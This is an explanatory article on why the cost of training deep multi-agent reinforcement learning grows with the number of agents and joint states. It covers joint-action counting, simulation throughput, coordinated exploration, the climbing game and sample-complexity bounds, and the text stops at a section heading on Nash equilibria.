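# Why training deep multi-agent reinforcement learning costs more as agents and joint states are added

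## Joint actions, joint states and what training cost means

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn together, by trial and error, how to act in a shared environment. Each agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward, which it learns to increase. Applications include warehouse robots, self-driving cars, automated trading and competitive video games. Since the mid-2010s, much of the field has relied on deep neural networks, and this work is called deep multi-agent reinforcement learning.

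Training deep multi-agent reinforcement learning systems takes a great deal of computation, and a common explanation is that the possible combinations of moves and positions grow exponentially as agents are added. If one robot has five possible moves, two robots have 25 combinations of moves and ten robots have almost ten million. Combinations of positions multiply in the same way. This growth alone does not show that training cost also rises exponentially, because "cost" covers several quantities, and most of them have little to do with the number of combinations.

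### From one robot to a team

In a simple example, a single robot moves around a warehouse floor of 10 by 10 cells. At each time step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal cell and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed, and this starts out more or less random. The robot plays through many episodes, each running from a starting position to the goal or to a time limit, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to a higher return. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less.

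Many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the return to expect from a state, or from taking a given action in that state. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α sets the size of the correction and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. For one robot with 100 cells and five actions, the estimates fit in a table of 500 entries.

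Tables become unworkable when states are numerous or continuous. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that tables also treat two nearly identical states as unrelated. A deep network can replace the table. It takes a description of the state as input and outputs a set of value estimates or action probabilities, and training adjusts its weights. What the network learns in one state also affects its outputs for similar states, which can help or hurt. Unlike a table, the network may therefore do well in states it has never visited.

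*POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) presents a widely configurable test environment in which several robots share a floor. Each robot picks its action individually, the simulator carries out all the actions at once, and robots that try to enter the same cell stay where they are. With several robots, whether "move right" works for one of them depends on what its neighbours do at the same moment.

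The standard model of such a situation is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of n agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). The transition function gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agents take actions a₁ to aₙ in state s. Those n actions, taken at the same time step, make up one joint action. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and joint action. In the basic version, every agent sees the whole state, and the agents may be teammates, rivals or something in between.

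Real robots rarely see the whole floor. A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) models teams in that position. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as a problem in which all agents receive one shared reward, but each gets only its own observation and must act on its own history of observations and actions. In the warehouse, each robot might see only the cells within a few steps of itself, so it needs its history to account for an obstacle it passed ten steps ago. The team's reward at each time step might be the number of robots that have just reached their goals, divided by the size of the team. POGEMA supports this reward.

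### Counting the combinations

The number of joint actions is the product of the agents' individual action counts, so n agents with A actions each have Aⁿ joint actions. A joint state is the full situation of the environment, including every agent's situation. The number of joint states grows in a similar way when each agent adds its own features to the state. If each robot can be in any of k local states, here the 100 cells, then n robots have up to kⁿ joint states.

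| Robots | Joint actions (5ⁿ) | Joint states, at most (100ⁿ) | Pairs of joint state and joint action | Coordinates that describe the joint state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 10,000 | 250,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,000,000 | 1.25 × 10⁸ | 6 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 10¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 10 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 10²⁰ | 9.8 × 10²⁶ | 20 |

The figures for joint states are upper limits. If no two robots can occupy the same cell, ten robots have about 6.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, which is only a small reduction. If the robots are also interchangeable, so that only the set of occupied cells matters, the count drops to about 1.7 × 10¹³, but this reduction doesn't apply when each robot has its own destination. The count rises in a version of the task where robots receive a new goal whenever they reach the old one, because a robot's local state then includes its current goal as well as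 its position. That makes 10,000 local states per robot and up to 10⁴⁰ joint states for ten robots.

The standard textbook example is level-based foraging, in which robots on a grid collect items and some items need several robots at once. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives each robot six actions, so three robots have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776. The state includes the positions of the robots and items, plus a yes-or-no flag for whether each item is still there. Each flag can double the number of states, regardless of the number of robots.

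The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents only if each new agent brings new decisions to make. Albrecht and colleagues describe a power plant with 1,000 control variables, each with k possible settings. A single controller for the whole plant has k¹⁰⁰⁰ possible actions. If ten agents control 100 variables each, each agent has k¹⁰⁰ possible actions, but there are still k¹⁰⁰⁰ joint actions because dividing the variables adds no new decisions. Adding a tenth robot to a warehouse does add decisions, so it multiplies the number of joint actions.

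The state space can stay the same size while the number of joint actions grows. In a repeated normal-form game, such as repeated rock-paper-scissors, the environment has a single state regardless of the number of players, even though ten players with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. Players may still want to remember past rounds, and the number of possible histories does grow. More generally, agents that have no position, load or other feature of their own in the environment add little or nothing to the state.

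Most multi-agent learning research assumes that agents move simultaneously, but some agents act in turn. *PettingZoo* (2020) describes a software library of multi-agent environments based on a formal model of turn-taking. In this model, one agent observes and acts, the game moves to a new state, and a "next agent" function determines who goes next. If the warehouse robots moved in turn, each decision would have five options, and the state would need one extra entry to record whose turn it is. A full round of ten robots would still have 5¹⁰ possible combinations of moves, but they would be spread over ten successive decisions. Later robots could also see what earlier ones had done, which would remove some of the guesswork.

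The number of possible joint policies explains why theorists regard Dec-POMDPs as so hard. Suppose each agent has two actions and two possible observations, and an episode lasts three steps. By Amato's formula, each agent then has seven possible observation histories. A deterministic policy assigns one of the two actions to each history, so each agent has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies. Two agents have 16,384 joint policies, and ten have about 10²¹. The number of joint policies grows exponentially with the number of agents and doubly exponentially with the length of the episode. Finding the best joint policy for a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, which means it takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case. But this result applies to computing an exact optimum, and it holds even when the environment is fully known.

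### The number of states and the size of the network

A network receives a description of the current joint state, not a list of all possible ones. Describing the positions of ten robots on a 100-cell grid takes 20 coordinates. An eleventh robot adds only two more coordinates but multiplies the number of joint states by 100, much as adding one digit to a phone number makes it only slightly longer but allows ten times as many numbers.

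The encoding determines how quickly the description grows. *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2025) describes agents that edit the tiles of a game map. Their networks receive the map plus one extra layer per agent, with a single 1 marking that agent's cell, so the input grows linearly with the number of agents. In POGEMA, a robot's view stays the same size regardless of how many robots there are. It consists of three square grids showing obstacles, other robots and the direction of the goal, each 2R + 1 cells wide for a viewing radius R. A radius of five gives 363 numbers.

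The same distinction applies to outputs. A Q-network with a separate output for every joint action of ten robots would need 9,765,625 of them, while a network with five outputs per robot needs 50. Amato describes a method between these extremes called the Multi-Agent Transformer. It selects the team's actions one agent at a time within a single time step, with each choice taking into account those already made. This reduces the number of options to consider from 5 × 5 × … × 5 to 5 + 5 + … + 5. However, agents need to know what others have chosen, so the team needs a central controller or a communication channel whenever it acts.

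Because the input's length grows only linearly with the number of agents, memory and network size need not grow as fast as the number of joint states. The problem can still be hard, since the network has to compute the right answer for inputs it has mostly never seen, and a function of even 20 coordinates can be simple or extremely complicated.

### Who learns what

The most direct way to train a team is to treat it as a single agent. A central policy receives every agent's observations and outputs a joint action, and any single-agent algorithm can train it. In the Q-learning rule above, the action a becomes the tuple (a₁, …, aₙ), and the maximum runs over all Aⁿ joint actions. Albrecht and colleagues call this central learning.

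In independent learning, by contrast, each agent runs its own single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Each robot then chooses among five actions, however large the team is. But the other robots are learning too, so each robot's environment keeps changing, which makes learning harder.

Albrecht and colleagues compared independent learners with a central learner on an 11 by 11 foraging grid with two robots and two items, one of which needed both robots. In every state, each independent learner had six actions to explore, while the central learner had 36. The independent learners improved faster, which Albrecht and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of actions. Both methods found the same optimal 13-step plan within the million training steps. With only two robots, the experiment illustrates the mechanism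 but gives little evidence of its scale.

Centralised training with decentralised execution lies between the two, and Amato calls it the most common approach. During training, the algorithm may use all available information, including the full state and every agent's observations, for example to train a value function that estimates how well the team is doing. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Many such systems also share parameters, so all agents use the same network. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the usual way to let these agents behave differently, which is to include each agent's index in its input so that the network can distinguish robot 3 from robot 7.

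### What a training run costs

The computation that goes into a result is roughly a product:

total computation ≈ number of runs × environment steps per run × computation per environment step

An environment step is one advance of the simulated world, in which all agents may act. The computation per step consists of simulating the world, running the networks to choose actions, and updating the networks. The update computation is averaged over steps because updates usually happen in batches.

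Researchers need several runs because the outcome depends partly on chance. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated drone to hover, using 500,000 environment steps per run. Five runs with the same random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, gave identical results. Five runs with different seeds ended with an average return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, on a task with only one agent. Albrecht and colleagues averaged their foraging results over 50 runs. Testing different algorithm settings requires further runs. The number of runs does not depend directly on the number of joint actions, but a method that becomes less reliable in larger teams will need more runs to produce a trustworthy average.

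Computation per step grows with the team, and for simulation the growth looks roughly linear. The simulator of Haridevan and colleagues completed 35,500 environment steps per second with two drones, 17,800 with five and 8,100 with ten, so each step took about 4.4 times as long with ten drones as with two. Skrynnik and colleagues similarly found that environment steps per second on their grid fell almost linearly as the number of robots rose. On graphics processors, the limit can instead be the total number of robots across all parallel worlds. In *HARL-A* (2025), a benchmark for competing teams of robots, throughput stops rising once this total exceeds what the processor can simulate. For a four-robot sumo match, this happened at around 5,000 worlds, or 20,000 robots. By that rule of thumb, doubling the robots in each world halves the number of worlds the processor can run before throughput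 levels off.

The networks add a similar amount of computation. Ten robots need ten action choices per step, and parameter sharing does not reduce that number, though it lets one processor handle all ten together. Networks that compare every pair of agents do work that grows with the square of the team size. This can slow training with hundreds of agents, but the growth is still far slower than exponential. The work does grow exponentially for a learner that enumerates joint actions. For ten robots, storing one four-byte value per joint action takes 39 megabytes for a single joint state, and every Q-learning update has to find the maximum of nearly ten million values.

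Published speeds often cover only part of this work. *R2D-RL* (2026) presents a simulated-soccer environment and reports a top speed of about 436 joint steps per second, or 37.7 million a day, excluding the time for choosing actions and updating networks. A billion steps at that rate would take almost four weeks. The same number would take 28 hours at 10,000 steps per second, which Skrynnik and colleagues regard as a good sign of an efficient environment.

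Steps can be counted in two units, and mixing them up can distort a comparison by a factor of n. An agent step is one agent's experience of one environment step, so ten robots that all act produce ten agent steps per environment step. The drone simulator ran 71,000 agent steps per second with two drones, 89,000 with five and 81,000 with ten, so by this measure it was no slower with more drones than with two. *GPUDrive* (2024) reports agent steps per second because the scenes in its driving simulator contain varying numbers of vehicles. Training software may count in either unit. RLlib, the reinforcement learning library of Ray, measures batch sizes in environment steps unless the user changes the setting, according to a reply to andrew-rosenfeld-ts in *batch size interpretation when training multiple policies*.

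The choice of unit also affects what "the same amount of training" means. A million environment steps with ten robots yield ten million agent steps. With parameter sharing, all ten million train one network. With separate networks, each gets a million, and a central learner gets a million samples of joint actions. Ten views of the same moment are also less useful for training than views of ten unrelated moments. In the level-design experiments, how teams compared with a single agent depended on what was held equal. When the researchers adjusted episode lengths so that teams of every size took the same number of actions, larger teams earned roughly the same reward as smaller ones or a single agent, with fewer reward computations, the slowest part of the simulation. When they also held the number of reward computations equal, the teams did slightly worse than a single agent on map shapes like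 those in training, but still did better on unfamiliar ones.

Sample complexity is the number of environment steps or episodes a learner needs to reach a stated quality of policy. Under the exponential argument, it grows with the number of combinations of joint state and joint action, because large joint spaces are hard to explore. Each environment step tries one joint action in one joint state. At 10,000 steps per second, trying every joint action once in every joint state of the warehouse would take 25 seconds with two robots, about three and a half hours with three, 99 years with five, and some 3 × 10¹⁵ years with ten. Any learner that succeeds with ten robots must therefore do so after trying a tiny fraction of the combinations.

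## Why exploration gets harder with each added agent

Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. Many researchers expect it to be especially hard in teams. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual reason, which is that the number of combinations of states and actions grows exponentially. According to this argument, each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions, and the reward depends on the whole joint action, so an agent cannot judge its own action in isolation. Because the agents do not know in advance which joint actions are good, they would have to try a large share of them, which would take exponentially long.

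Adding an agent multiplies the number of joint actions whenever that agent brings new decisions, as a new warehouse robot does. The conclusion also depends on the two claims about rewards, which hold in only some tasks. Learners can also fail on tasks with very few joint actions, for a reason unrelated to how many there are.

### A single joint action that pays

The argument holds in full for a task that works like a combination lock with one dial per agent. Each of n agents picks one of A actions without seeing the others' choices. One of the Aⁿ joint actions earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. If every agent chooses uniformly at random, each try succeeds with probability 1/Aⁿ, so the first success takes Aⁿ tries on average. With five actions each, that means 25 tries for two agents and almost ten million for ten.

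Never repeating a failed joint action cuts the average number of tries only by about half, to (Aⁿ + 1)/2. No method can beat that average if every joint action is equally likely to be the rewarded one, because each failure rules out only one candidate. A neural network doesn't help either, since a long run of zero rewards gives it nothing to generalise from.

*Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for two agents that want to see every joint action at least once. If there are m joint actions and the agents always agree to try the least-tried one, they need m steps. If they choose at random, they need m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) steps on average, which grows like m ln m, because towards the end they mostly repeat joint actions they have already seen. With five actions each, two agents need 25 steps if they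 coordinate and about 95 if they choose at random. For ten agents, the same formula gives about 9.8 million and 163 million. Coordination therefore reduces the number of steps by a factor of almost 17 for ten agents, compared with almost 4 for two, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of agents under either strategy.

Realistic tasks often contain steps that succeed only when several agents act together. *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents that have to pick up a heavy object on a grid. While they are far from it, they can explore separately, and random movement may work well enough. Once both stand next to it, they have to choose the pick-up action in the same time step. If each has six actions, as in level-based foraging, agents acting at random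 will do this once in 36 tries on average. With an object that needed four agents, it would take 1,296 tries. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of agents that have to act together, which can be much smaller than the number in the environment.

### Rewards that split into parts

Now suppose the team's reward is a sum, r₁(a₁) + r₂(a₂) + … + rₙ(aₙ), where each term depends on one agent's action. Ten agents with five actions each still have 9,765,625 joint actions, but the agents no longer need to search them all. If each agent sees its own term and the rewards contain no noise, all ten can try their five actions in parallel in five steps.

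The task stays easy even if the agents see only the total. They can start from any joint action and change one agent's action at a time, so any change in the total must come from that agent. This takes 1 + n(A − 1) steps, or 41 for ten agents with five actions each, and grows linearly with the number of agents. In practice, agents usually explore at the same time, which makes the total harder to interpret and slows learning. Even so, a huge number of joint actions does not by itself mean that the agents must try many of them.

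Liu and colleagues analysed another case between the extremes, in which two agents have l actions each and the payoff depends on only one agent's action, but the team does not know whose. Searching each agent's actions separately finds the best payoff within 2l steps, while searching the pairs can take l² − l + 1. For five actions, the limits are 10 and 21 steps. The second limit assumes the pairs are tried in the worst possible order. Since l of the l² pairs earn the highest payoff, agents that pick pairs at random find one after l tries on average. The proof therefore shows how slow a badly ordered search can be, but gives no reason to expect random play to be slow. If ten agents had five actions each and only one agent's choice mattered, random play would still take five tries on average.

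The same reasoning applies to states. In the Push-Box task, two agents push a heavy box around a grid of 15 by 15 cells and earn a reward when the box reaches a wall. The agents and the box have up to about 11.4 million (225³) joint positions, but the reward depends only on the position of the box, which has 225 possible values.

### Rewards that give hints

In the combination lock, rewards don't guide agents towards good joint actions, because a nearly correct joint action earns the same as a completely wrong one. Many other tasks reward partial progress. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a common benchmark in which a team of agents fights small battles in the video game StarCraft II, has a version with dense rewards and one with sparse rewards. In the dense version, agents gain reward for damaging enemies and lose some for taking damage. In the sparse version, they earn a reward only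 for winning.

Liu and colleagues trained several methods on both versions, including QMIX, a widely used method that learns a separate value function for each agent and combines these into an estimate for the team. In a battle of three soldiers against three, QMIX won 97.9% of its test episodes with dense rewards and none with sparse ones. In a battle of two soldiers against one stronger enemy, it won 97.1% with dense rewards and none with sparse ones. Both versions had the same agents, actions and states, so the size of the joint space cannot explain the difference.

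Liu and colleagues note, though, that dense rewards may be very difficult or infeasible to design in many real applications. Dense rewards can also lead agents to act in ways that hurt the team. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents that had to pass through a narrow corridor, four from each side, with a reward based on distance to the goal. Near the entrance, agents that head straight for their goals collide and hold up the team. Some have to move out of the way first and receive a lower reward for a while.

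### When several agents have to change at once

The most common exploration rule, ε-greedy, has each agent take the action it currently rates best with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. This works tolerably well when one agent can improve the result alone, but very badly when several agents have to change their behaviour in the same time step.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and each agent has five actions. At each step, an agent then picks any particular action other than its current highest-valued action with probability 0.05/5 = 0.01. If k agents explore independently, they all pick a particular combination of these other actions in the same step with probability 0.01ᵏ.

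| Agents that must switch together | Average wait with ε = 0.05 | Same wait at 10,000 steps per second | Average wait with fully random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 steps | 0.01 seconds | 5 steps |
| 2 | 10,000 steps | 1 second | 25 steps |
| 3 | 1 million steps | 100 seconds | 125 steps |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ steps | 12 days | 3,125 steps |
| 10 | 10²⁰ steps | about 320 million years | 9,765,625 steps |

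These are waiting times for a single occurrence, and one good result among many bad ones may barely change what an agent has learned. They also leave out the time the agents may need to reach a situation where the switch is rewarded, such as standing next to a heavy object.

A higher ε shortens the wait but disrupts learning more as the team grows. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives the probability that at least one of n agents explores in a step as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.05, a lone agent explores in 5% of steps, but in a team of ten, at least one agent explores in 40% of steps. At ε = 0.5, this rises to 99.9% for the team of ten, so its agents almost never find out how well an action works when no teammate is exploring. They may also adapt to a teammate's random action as if it were a lasting change, which disturbs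 the other agents in turn.

Some tasks require the team to keep up its new behaviour for many steps, and *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for doing this. At the start of each episode, the method draws a random signal and gives it to every agent. The signal influences all their choices until the episode ends, and a term in the training objective encourages different signals to produce recognisably different team behaviour. One draw can thus change what every agent does, so coordinated exploration doesn't depend on the agents happening to deviate at the same time. However, the team can only try the joint behaviours its signals have come to represent, and these may not include the best one.

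Mahajan and colleagues compared their method, MAVEN, with QMIX on a ten-step game. The best policy earns 13 and has to choose one joint action at the start and a different one at the end. Over 20 random initialisations, QMIX's median return plateaued at 10, while MAVEN's reached 13. Amato describes MAVEN as very influential but complex, and notes that more recent methods can outperform it.

Mahajan and colleagues also proved that, in certain games and for a fixed number of steps, raising QMIX's exploration rate lowers its probability of learning the best action. This happens because QMIX requires that its estimate of the team's value never fall when one agent's value rises. The restriction lets each agent pick its own best action without checking all Aⁿ combinations, but it prevents QMIX from accurately representing the values in games where one agent's best action depends on what another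 does. In one game with nine joint actions, the best pair of actions earned 10.4, six pairs earned 10 and two earned 0. After trying all nine equally often, QMIX valued the best pair at 6.08 and one of the pairs worth 10 at 11.87, so it chose the wrong pair.

### The climbing game

Ordinary learners can miss the best joint action even without QMIX's restriction. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) shows this with the climbing game. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward in the corresponding cell. The last column shows the row agent's average reward if its partner chooses at random.

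| Row agent's action | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The agents get the highest reward, 11, when both play action 1. But early in training each agent's partner acts more or less randomly, and action 1 then has the worst average for the row agent. Action 3 looks best because it never leads to a penalty. It also looks best to the other agent, whose averages for actions 1, 2 and 3 are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore drift towards action 3 and a reward of 5.

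In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, the agents then improved one step at a time. While one kept playing action 3, the other found that action 2 earned 6 instead of 5. The first agent then switched to action 2 as well, which raised the reward to 7, and both stayed there. If either agent now tries action 1 alone, the reward drops from 7 to −30. They earn 11 only if both switch to action 1 at the same time. Both agents playing action 2 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own policy alone.

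Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as occurring when an inferior equilibrium gives a higher average reward than a better one against arbitrary actions by the partner. How often the partner must choose the best action before a learner prefers it depends on the payoffs. In the climbing game, if the partner divides its remaining choices evenly, the row agent prefers action 1 only when the partner plays it more than about 61% of the time. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a milder game in which a match on the best action gives a reward of 3 and a failed attempt gives −6. The threshold there is 40%, but a partner choosing randomly among three actions plays the best one only 33% of the time, so learners still tend to avoid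 it.

Giving agents more information does not necessarily solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that could see each other's actions and learned a value for each of the nine pairs. These agents did little better, because each still weighted those values by how often it expected its partner to play each action. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared agents that learned from their own value functions with agents that trained on a shared one covering both agents' actions. Both kinds ended up playing action 3, probably because they stopped exploring too early to reach even the slightly higher payoff of 7.

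The climbing game has only nine joint actions, so agents can try each one many times, and the game is hard for a different reason from the combination lock. Adding agents makes this difficulty worse too. If each agent has three actions, one random partner makes the matching choice with probability 1/3, two partners both do so with probability 1/9, and nine partners all do so with probability 1/19,683. A reward of 11 for a full match therefore adds 3.67 to the average value of an agent's action with one partner, but only about 0.0006 with nine.

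A larger team can face both difficulties at once. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used a version of the game in which the best action is rewarded only if everyone chooses it. A network that estimated a separate value for every joint action did not learn the correct values in the available training time, which the study attributes to the large number of joint actions. Networks that split the value into parts at least ranked the inferior actions correctly.

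One remedy is to use optimistic agents, which judge each action by the best result it has ever produced, assuming their partners will eventually learn to cooperate. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of several algorithms on the climbing game. Ordinary Q-learning found the best pair of actions in 16% of them, even with a carefully tuned exploration schedule, while optimistic Q-learning found it in all of them. But when the reward for one pair varied randomly around an average of 7, the optimistic agents' success rate fell to 7%, because they mistook lucky rewards for typical ones. A compromise that learns quickly from good results and slowly from bad ones succeeded in 100% of trials without noise and 82% with that one noisy reward, but in none when all the rewards were noisy.

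*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applied a similar idea to a deep learning method, which then reached the best pair where the ordinary version reached a worse one. Optimism can fail when two pairs are equally good and a mismatch is penalized, because each agent may aim for a different pair. In a game of this type, Claus and Boutilier's purely optimistic agents did poorly, but agents that also considered how likely their partner was to match them reached one of the best pairs every time.

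### Methods for exploring as a team

Most deep learning methods for coordinated exploration try to direct the team towards the small part of the joint space that matters. The method of Liu and colleagues does this by giving the agents shared goals. It first counts how often each value of individual state features, such as one coordinate of the box, has occurred. It favours features that the team has explored unevenly, picks a rarely seen value from past experience, and rewards all agents for reaching that state together. It later moves on to combinations of features, so the search goes from small spaces to larger ones. Separate policies do the exploring, so the team's main policies can pursue the actual reward.

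The method was tested on three tasks with sparse rewards: Push-Box and two tasks in which a pair of agents had to hold doors open for each other. It solved all three in every run within 3 million environment steps. At that point, ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning with a bonus for new states and two earlier methods for coordinated exploration had a success rate of zero.

The earlier methods eventually reached 80% success on the first door task, but they needed 381 and 384 million steps, while the new method needed 2.4 million. Part of this gap may reflect other design choices, since the earlier methods collected long stretches of experience between updates. Liu and colleagues tried shorter stretches, but this did not help.

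On the sparse-reward version of the three-against-three StarCraft battle, their method won 47.7% of episodes, compared with 11.7% for QMIX with a bonus for new states. It won only 9.4% when it searched the full state space directly, which suggests that much of its advantage came from starting with small spaces. No method won any episodes on a harder map, where three agents had to scatter five enemies and fight them one by one.

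Schäfer and colleagues instead look for situations where coordination might matter. Their method, EMAX, trains five value functions for each agent, starting from different random weights and learning from different samples of experience. If an action's result depends heavily on what teammates do, its rewards vary and the five estimates tend to disagree. The agent adds a bonus proportional to this disagreement to each action's average estimate, then picks the action with the highest total. It therefore keeps trying actions that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, such as picking up a heavy object. As the team learns to succeed reliably, the disagreement and the bonus shrink.

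Adding EMAX to independent Q-learners almost tripled their final returns on 11 tasks in which each agent had its own reward. On 21 tasks with a shared reward, EMAX raised the final returns of independent Q-learning by 60%, of a method that adds up the agents' values by 47%, and of QMIX by 538%. The last figure is so large partly because plain QMIX received no reward on several tasks.

Better exploration is only one reason for these gains. EMAX also averages the five estimates to make training more stable, and chooses each action by a vote among them during testing. Replacing its exploration rule with ε-greedy lowered performance in one foraging task, so the rule does seem to matter. In another foraging task, agents trained with EMAX moved closer to food and chose to pick it up together more often. EMAX needs extra computation, which grows with the number of value functions. In the warehouse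 task where the researchers varied that number, five were enough and eight sometimes did worse.

Many other methods give agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which can be judged for each agent or for the whole team. Son and colleagues found that a bonus based on each agent's own state worked better than one based on the joint state, because novelty is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) points out that agents that search separately often duplicate each other's work. Its method rewards each agent for observations that affect how unusual the team's joint situation is. The best results came from combining this reward with an individual one, so the two findings may be compatible.

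Exploration bonuses can also harm teamwork. An agent that goes off to explore temporarily lowers the team's reward, and its teammates may respond by abandoning a plan that was working. In the corridor task, Son and colleagues found that simply adding the bonus to the reward worked with a weight of 0.1, but not with 0.02 or 1. Their own method, which limits exploration to what won't reduce the team's performance, did well without such a weight.

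Most of these experiments compare methods on fairly small teams of fixed size. They show that coordinated exploration can greatly reduce the amount of experience needed, but provide little evidence of how that reduction changes as agents are added.

### Agents in separate copies of a problem

Extra agents can also make exploration faster if each one works in its own copy of the environment. Adding agents then doesn't increase the number of joint actions in each copy, because their actions never combine. *Graph Exploration for Effective Multi-agent Q-Learning* (Zhaikhan and Sayed, 2023) illustrates the difference with a search for a hidden object. One agent can find the object and tell the rest, but if the agents also have to lift it, they all have to act at once.

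Running separate copies of the environment in parallel saves time but does not necessarily reduce the total number of steps needed. If 1,000 teams of ten robots each worked on their own copy of the combination lock, one team would find the winning joint action after each had taken about 9,800 steps on average, instead of the 9.8 million a single team would need. Together, the teams would still take about 9.8 million steps.

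Exploring copies of an environment in parallel also saves only a limited amount of time. In *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026) studied agents that explore copies of an unknown environment in phases. In each phase, every agent plays one episode of H steps, and the algorithm then pools the results and assigns new policies. They proved that if there are H phases, the number of agents needed to learn how the environment works grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps. With only ρ phases, where ρ is less than H, the required number of agents is at least of order A^(H/ρ)/ρ, where A is the number of actions.

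For episodes of ten steps with five actions per step, a single phase would take on the order of 5¹⁰ agents, or about 9.8 million. Ten robots with five actions each have the same number of joint actions, because ten choices combine in as many ways whether one agent makes them in sequence or a team makes them at once. With ten phases, the agents can work out the sequence one step at a time, because they see which state each action leads to and can use that in the next phase. A team that makes all ten choices at once gets no such intermediate information unless the reward provides it.

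## What the theorems say about sample complexity

The combination lock proves that some tasks require a team to try an exponential number of joint actions. Learning theorists ask more broadly how much experience an algorithm needs to succeed in every Markov game of a given size. Until 2021, the proven bounds on this experience for general Markov games with many agents grew with the number of joint actions. Newer algorithms avoid that growth, but they guarantee only a stable joint policy, which may not be a good one, and they still need more experience as the number of joint states rises.

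### How to read a bound

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, measure sample complexity in samples and require the learner to reach the stated accuracy with high probability. A sample is one environment step: a joint state, a joint action and the next state that follows. For a Markov game with n agents, the bounds depend mainly on four quantities:

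- S is the number of joint states.
- Aᵢ is the number of actions available to agent i. The product of all the Aᵢ, written ∏Aᵢ, is the number of joint actions.
- H is the horizon, or the number of steps in an episode.
- ε is the accuracy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a return lies between 0 and H. If the goal is an equilibrium, ε is the most that any agent could still gain by deviating.

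An upper bound comes from a particular algorithm and gives a number of samples that is enough in every game of a given size. A lower bound applies to all algorithms and gives a number of samples that at least one game of that size requires. Neither bound predicts how long training will take on a specific task, which may be much easier than the worst case. The formulas also leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they are better for comparing rates of growth than for planning a training run.

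Comparing results requires checking what each paper counts and how its learner gets experience. Some papers count episodes instead of samples, and each episode contains H samples. In ordinary play, the learner sees only the states its agents reach. With a generative model, it has a simulator that it can set to any state and joint action, so it never has to find its way to a distant state.

### Estimating the whole game

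The most direct approach is to estimate the entire game and then solve the estimate. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, the learner draws N samples for every combination of time step, joint state and joint action, and records how often each next state follows. It then computes an equilibrium of the estimated game. There are S × H × ∏Aᵢ combinations, and N has to be of order H³/ε², which gives a total of

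S H⁴ ∏Aᵢ / ε² samples.

The product appears because, in a general Markov game, the outcomes of one joint action need not be related to those of another. If three robots have tried "left, left, up" in some state, they have learned nothing about "left, left, down". To fill in the full table, a learner must estimate each entry separately, and every added agent multiplies the number of entries. Theorists call the resulting exponential growth in sample complexity the curse of multiagency.

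A learner may not need the full table, however. It depends on what kind of solution the learner is looking for.

### Nash equilibria keep the exponential

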